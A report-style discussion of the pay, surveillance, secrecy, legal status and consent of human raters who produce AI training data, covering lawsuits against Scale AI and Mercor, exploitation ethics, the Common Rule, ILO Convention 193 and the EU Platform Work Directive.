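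The stops and starts come partly from how developers train models. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. Once the chemists have produced a batch of data, the work pauses while the developer tests how it affected the model. The developer may then want a different kind of data, or no more data. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry. The vendor often knows little about the developer's plans and has good reason to keep more people on call than it needs, because it doesn't pay them to wait.

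### Training a system to do one's old job

Many of these specialists believe AI has already taken their work. Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the company began using ChatGPT for them, then took a job writing a science fiction screenplay for an AI developer. Ernest was an online tutor until his employer replaced him with a chatbot. In the union's survey, 52% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own.

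None of this shows that a particular rater's work caused anyone to lose a job. Chris and Ernest lost theirs before they started training AI, and what respondents believe about the purpose of their work isn't evidence of its effect. It is clearer that training a model can reduce the need for more training work. A linguist Dzieza interviewed had to find questions that the model couldn't answer. In late 2025 this became so hard that the linguist went from finishing three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and the linguist then went five months without work.

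### Monitoring software

Mercor tracked its workers' time with Insightful, a program that recorded their computer activity. If one worker, Chris, stopped typing for a few minutes, the program prompted him to say whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. After seeing colleagues disappear when they exceeded the target time, he began switching the program off while he read the instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over. This makes the target look achievable, so Mercor has no reason to change it.

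Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people who break the ban on using AI. They also have a reason to check identities, because people buy and sell accounts. But tight deadlines can encourage the cheating that the software is supposed to prevent. When the target time for one retail expert's tasks fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned Insightful off and asked a chatbot to help write prompts that the model would fail.

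Europe has the most detailed dispute over monitoring. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting, gives the main allegations:

- Up to 19 trackers follow people while they work on Outlier, and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds.
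- Workers have to send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, and repeat the check without being told why.

DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of an entire work session. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Noyb also alleges that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people were working. Such code would be hard to explain as a way to check workers' hours.

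Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). By early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026).

Some employers in the business accept limits on monitoring. In 2024, contractors at Accenture who work on Google's help pages negotiated a union contract that bans software for tracking keystrokes and mouse movements.

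### Secrecy

Managers at Mercor called the developer only "the client" and gave each project a codename. Workers who discovered the client's name could not tell even their colleagues. Developers have a reason for secrecy, since competitors could learn from a list of projects what a developer's models do badly.

This silence makes a year's experience hard for raters to describe on a résumé or use to negotiate better pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that it is a source of the developers' "pricing power". It also stops vendors from telling people what their work is for. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, MTurk workers were more willing to label medical images when they were told the purpose. One worker in the union's interviews had labelled satellite images and still wondered what the images were for.

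### Lawsuits over pay and employment status

The main legal question in the US is whether raters are independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes his allegation that Scale attracted workers by promising $25 to $40 an hour and then used software to reduce their pay. He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

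California law presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, a company has to prove that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A vendor that sells training data will struggle to prove the second condition when the person's job is to produce it.

Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case while denying liability, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers only people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Because the case settled, the court didn't decide whether the raters were employees.

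Courts may still rule in other cases. Dzieza reports that by March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, all alleging that it controlled them too closely to call them contractors. In one, a worker claims to have accepted a project without knowing that it involved recording sexually explicit scripts, and to have risked losing access to the platform by refusing. In May, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reported a suit against a startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The suit alleges that the startup misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits.

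## What are raters owed?

Courts can decide whether a rater is an employee, but not whether a legal wage is fair. Many raters also work where the minimum wage is very low or doesn't cover contractors, so the law leaves developers and vendors to decide much of what raters are owed.

### When both sides gain

Suppose a rater's next-best job pays $2 an hour, and an hour of her ratings is worth $12 to the developer after its other costs. Any wage between $2 and $12 leaves both sides better off. At $3 an hour, she gains $1 and the developer gains $9.

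The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and benefit, because they may divide the gain unfairly. He suggested judging the division by comparing the price with the one a competitive market would produce, where neither side can take advantage of the other's special predicament. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist ten times the normal fee fails this test. The test is less useful for raters, because if thousands of people want the work, the competitive wage may well be about $3.

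Ruth Sample argued for a broader account of exploitation, in which people can wrong others by profiting from their unmet basic needs or from an injustice done to them, even at the market price.

Matt Zwolinski has defended low-wage factory jobs in poor countries against this kind of criticism. A worker who takes such a job presumably thinks it better than her other options, so banning it may take away her best one. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on exploitation, which he co-wrote, discusses a related puzzle. A developer doesn't wrong Kenyans by hiring none of them, so it seems odd that hiring a willing Kenyan at $3 could be worse.

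A rescue case from the philosopher Joe Horton suggests an answer. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both only by letting it crush his arms. He may refuse to make that sacrifice. But if he goes in and could save both children without further harm to himself, it would be wrong to save only one. Similarly, a developer may be free not to hire raters, but wrong to hire them at $3 if it could easily pay $5.

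A developer could often pay raters more. The budget for 10,000 comparisons in the section on costs included 3,000 paid hours, so an extra $2 an hour would add $6,000, or $9,000 with the vendor's share. But an AI judge could do the same comparisons for $200, so a developer facing higher wages might stop hiring raters for routine requests. Zwolinski's worry is realistic for work that AI can replace, but less so where the developer needs to know what people think.

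His argument also depends on workers knowing what they are choosing. A contractor who accepts a job at $40 an hour but earns $24 an hour because waiting and tests are unpaid did not choose the lower rate. Vendors that hide unpaid time therefore can't justify it by appealing to the rater's choice.

### Three standards for pay

Suppose a chatbot developer hires raters in a country where the minimum wage is $1.50 an hour and a family needs about $3 an hour from a full-time job to live decently. The developer pays $20 an hour for the same work in the US.

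| Standard | Pay | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum wage | $1.50 | A public authority set it, and other employers follow it | It may not cover basic needs |
| Local living wage | $3 | It meets basic needs | Estimates of the cost of living differ |
| Equal pay | $20 | The work and its value to the developer are the same | The developer may stop hiring there |

A contractor needs to earn more than the living wage for each paid hour, because some of her work is unpaid and she covers her own expenses. If the living wage is $3 an hour and only 60% of her working time is paid, she needs $5 per paid hour, plus enough to cover expenses such as a computer and insurance. The WageIndicator Foundation, which collects wage data, publishes a "Living Tariff" for freelancers and gig workers that allows for costs like these.

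Paying raters the same in every country has the strongest claim to fairness, since a good comparison is worth the same wherever the rater lives. It would also remove the main reason to buy a European account on the black market. But $20 buys far more in some countries than in others, and a wage many times the local norm could draw nurses and teachers out of jobs their neighbours need.

A living wage for all working hours is the most defensible minimum of the three. Paying less leaves people who work full time on a profitable product unable to support themselves. Fairness may require more when the developer gains a lot, but it is much harder to say how much more.

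### Worker or research subject?

If raters are research subjects, someone other than the developer may have to review how the developer treats them. In the US, the Common Rule requires an institutional review board (IRB) to oversee research on human subjects. The rule applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, so it doesn't cover many private developers.

In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) asked when the US Common Rule covers people who do crowd work. The rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information that they then use, study or analyse. Researchers who randomly assign workers to two ways of writing questions, to see which gives better questions, are studying the workers. But researchers who pay people to mark the parts of speech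 in a text are studying language, because the labels come from the workers but describe the text.

Their main argument is that the same task should get the same classification whoever does it. Researchers sometimes label data themselves, and a researcher who does so isn't experimenting on herself, so a crowd worker doing the same task isn't a human subject either. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one. Kaushik and his co-authors conclude that ordinary labellers contribute labour to the research team and that employment and workplace safety law should protect them.

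Review boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Under Loyola University's guidance, any project counts if it gathers data by interacting with people and will be published. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things, products or policies may not count. New York University's board considered building language datasets exempt from its oversight, even when the work involved experiments on how to collect the data, according to *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021). Some of those experiments would be research on the workers under the test in Kaushik and colleagues.

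Rating chatbot answers can be labour or participation in research. InstructGPT's raters applied OpenAI's instructions, so their judgements were mostly labour. PRISM's participants were research subjects, because the study compared their preferences with their backgrounds. If a developer simply asks a rater which answer she likes, her role is harder to classify. Her choice is arguably information about her, since the reward model is meant to predict what people prefer. The symmetry argument is also weaker here, because a researcher who could mark nouns in her place can't report her preferences for her.

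The rule also has a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, remove their names and release it, and another team can then use the data to study the workers. The two studies may both be exempt from review, although a single team doing both would need it. In one case, researchers took datasets that other teams had released and trained models to predict which worker had written a text. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the rule to researchers who *release* such data, and having boards consider a series of related studies together. That would be difficult in machine learning, where people often think of the question after collecting the data.

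In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers who discuss the ethics of crowd work usually stop at pay and overlook harm from the tasks themselves. Because the Common Rule was not written with crowd platforms in mind, they recommend returning to the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They regard crowd workers as human participants and, according to *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), hold that paying them doesn't excuse researchers from seeking ethical approval. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers that Shmueli's team found at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethical review or an exemption from one.

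The legal disagreement over whether raters are workers or research subjects matters less than it seems to, because either category can leave a rater unprotected. Employment law does not cover all workers, and US contractors have no right to a minimum wage. The rules protecting research subjects help a rater only if her employer answers to a review board.

### Consent to a task about self-harm

Suppose a rater compares chatbots' replies to people who say they want to hurt themselves. If she applies the developer's guidelines, she is a worker by Kaushik's test. If the developer also asks whether she has ever harmed herself and checks whether that affects her ratings, she becomes a research subject as well. The messages are equally upsetting either way, so her protection shouldn't depend on the extra question.

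The Belmont principles apply to both versions. Respect for persons means that she decides freely and knows what she is agreeing to. Beneficence means limiting harm, for example by capping daily exposure and giving her someone to talk to. Justice concerns who gets the work. A developer distributes the burden unfairly if it sends this queue to the raters who can least afford to refuse it and gives the recipes to everyone else.

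| | What she should know before accepting |
|---|---|
| Content | The messages concern self-harm, how many she will see in an hour, how graphic they are, and whether real users wrote them |
| Purpose | Whether her choices will train a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, or only test one |
| Client | The developer's name or, if that is secret, what kind of organisation it is |
| Data | Who will receive her ratings, personal details and activity records, how long they will keep them, and whether anyone may publish or study them |

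The vendor should tell her this before any unpaid test, when she has the least to lose by leaving. A consent form gives her little choice if she will lose her job by not signing it, so the vendor should also offer her other work at similar pay and pay her for what she has already done.

If a rater later withdraws consent, the developer can delete her ratings from its files, but it can't easily remove their influence from a chatbot it has already trained. The developer should tell raters this at the start.

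Letting people refuse also changes the ratings. Raters who have harmed themselves may be more likely to opt out, although they may be the best judges of which replies would help. A developer shouldn't press them to stay, but it could recruit a small group who want to do this work, pay them well, and treat them openly as research participants.

### Telling raters what they are training

A rater who knows what her work is for can refuse to help build something she objects to, such as a weapon or a system that will replace her colleagues. She may also be more willing to do the work, and can describe it to her next employer.

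Developers have good reasons to withhold some information from raters. Competitors could use it, and raters who know which company's model wrote an answer may judge the company instead of the answer. Neither reason justifies hiding everything. The vendor can explain the purpose of the work without revealing which model wrote which answer, and can name the client once the project ends.

### Contesting rejections

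The case for letting raters appeal is that checks sometimes reject honest work, and a few rejections can keep someone from getting future jobs. Turkopticon, an organisation of MTurk workers, has campaigned against mass rejections. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites that campaign and Turkopticon's guidelines for academics who hire on the platform.

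Appeals look affordable, though developers may object that they are slow and expose golden questions. In the budget for 10,000 comparisons, the developer discards about 7,500 of 37,500 judgements. If raters appeal one in ten of these rejections and a reviewer spends five minutes on each appeal, at $50 an hour, the reviews take about 63 hours and cost $3,125, or 3.5% of the $90,000 total. The developer can protect its golden questions by showing the rater one disputed item and retiring it afterwards. It has no grounds to reject an honest choice on a question of taste, where no answer is correct.

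### Sharing the gains

Raters help create products that may earn money for years, while most of them get a single payment. Developers who oppose giving raters a share of later profits can point out that nobody can trace a sale to one rater. Raters may also prefer a guaranteed payment now to an uncertain share later.

A share might not be worth much either. One per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, divided among 30,000 contractors (the number it hired in 2025), would come to about $205 each. Someone who waits eight unpaid hours a week would get more from being paid for two weeks of that waiting, which would come to $240 at the union survey's median wage of $15 an hour. Profit-sharing makes the most sense for specialists when the vendor repeatedly sells work that is identifiably theirs, such as a set of legal test cases.

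Raters may also be owed credit, which costs less than pay. If raters extend the research team, as Kaushik's team argues, it is odd for researchers to thank colleagues who checked a few labels and not the people who made thousands. Not every rater wants to be named alongside a dataset of toxic messages, so researchers should ask first. A reference confirming what a rater did and how well would probably help her more than being named.

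### The ILO's platform work convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch, the US and New Zealand were among those that voted against it, and the UK abstained.

The treaty covers both online and in-person platform work, including work by the self-employed. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among its examples of such work. However, a "digital labour platform" must use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate the work, so a vendor that assigns everything by hand might not be covered. Countries can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they face special problems, if they explain why.

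Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), countries that ratify must take measures so that:

- the facts of the work, more than the contract, determine whether someone is an employee;
- platforms pay what they owe on time and explain any deductions;
- workers learn about automated monitoring before they start;
- workers can ask for a written explanation of harmful automated decisions, and for a review if the platform suspends them or withholds pay;
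- workers can leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health.

The duties are weakest on contractors' pay. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, where one applies, but governments only have to consider extending this to the self-employed. A rater whose contract excludes pay for waiting also gains nothing from the duty to pay what is owed.

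Some of the treaty's duties depend on how courts interpret them. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the right to leave protects online workers from continued exposure to harmful content. But a rater worn down by months of disturbing messages might struggle to show an imminent danger. De Stefano also argues that a "review" must involve a person who can reverse the decision, though the treaty requires only "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The ILO had planned a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time.

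The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't bind any country before June 2027. Unions are pressing governments to ratify it, including in Mauritius (BWI, *Mauritius*) and the Philippines (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*).

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires the law to presume that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

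Other rights also cover the genuinely self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend a person or close their account. If an automated system contributes to a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. It may not use automated systems to collect data on people's emotional state or private conversations, or any personal data when they aren't working or offering to work. Raters can take their performance record with them, which would help people who can't otherwise prove their experience. Platforms must also provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another and to their representatives.

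EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write all this into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, citing EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

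*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by December 1. France's labour minister had said France would be late. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission only urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

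The delay matters because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. Until a country passes its own law, a rater there generally can't sue a platform for breaking the new rules, although existing data protection law still applies.

### A rater hired through a vendor abroad

If a rater works for a vendor in California, her protection depends mainly on where she is located. The table is based on the assumption that the vendor counts as a platform.

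| Rater's country | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Applies through Italian law | Applies only if Italy ratifies |
| Germany | Waits for a German law | Applies only if Germany ratifies |
| Philippines | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the Philippines ratifies |

The directive covers work performed in the EU wherever the platform is based, so a rater in Italy can use it against a Californian vendor. A rater in the Philippines can't use it, even if the vendor is in Milan and the chatbot serves Europeans. A vendor could avoid the directive by hiring outside the EU, where pay is often lower anyway.

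If the Philippines ratified the convention, it would have to protect platform workers in its territory. Getting a Californian company to comply would be harder. The convention says that the law of the country where people work should "preferably" govern their terms, but it allows exceptions and takes the contract into account. De Stefano argues that platforms shouldn't be able to avoid workers' rights by sending disputes to a distant court. This is persuasive, since a worker in Manila could hardly pursue $200 of unpaid wages in San Francisco, but the convention doesn't state it outright.

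Long chains of companies create a further problem. The directive requires countries to give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those a platform hires directly, where appropriate by making both the platform and the intermediary liable. This helps if the developer runs the platform and a vendor only supplies the people. If the vendor runs the platform, the developer is just a customer, and neither law gives customers comparable duties. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house has asked for stronger rules in food delivery and suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Nobody there has proposed anything similar for chatbot training.

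### Voluntary standards

Where the law doesn't protect raters, they depend on standards that companies accept voluntarily. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform gets a point only if Fairwork finds enough evidence that it meets a standard. Fairwork also reports changes that companies have made after talking to its researchers.

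Those changes are encouraging, but they don't show that scores raise pay. A company may already have planned the change, and companies that cooperate with researchers may differ from those that refuse. A convincing test would compare raters' hourly earnings over time, counting unpaid hours, on scored platforms and similar unscored ones. Public scores also put little pressure on chatbot developers as long as outsiders don't know which vendors they use.

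A minimum that the platform enforces is more promising. Prolific has long required researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommended more. The rule applies to everyone who posts a study, so it doesn't rely on each researcher's conscience. Its weak point is the estimate of how long the task takes, which Prolific can check against participants' actual times. MTurk has no such minimum, and *Ethics Whitepaper* cites research which found that pay there was often below $2 an hour, even before counting all the unpaid work. The comparison suggests that minimums work but doesn't prove it, because the two sites attract different tasks and people.

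Individual employers can set their own minimum hourly rate. *Fair Work* (2019) describes a short script that an employer adds to an MTurk task. Workers report how long the task took, and the script pays a bonus if they earned less than the employer's chosen rate. This only helps workers whose employers already want to pay fairly.

A developer has more power than any of these schemes, because it can write terms into its contract with the vendor. It could require the vendor to pay a living wage for all hours (including tests and waiting), have a person hear appeals, and let raters refuse disturbing work without losing other tasks. It would also have to check that the vendor complies, for instance by having an outside auditor survey raters without the vendor present. If the developer published the results, raters could compare vendors before signing up.
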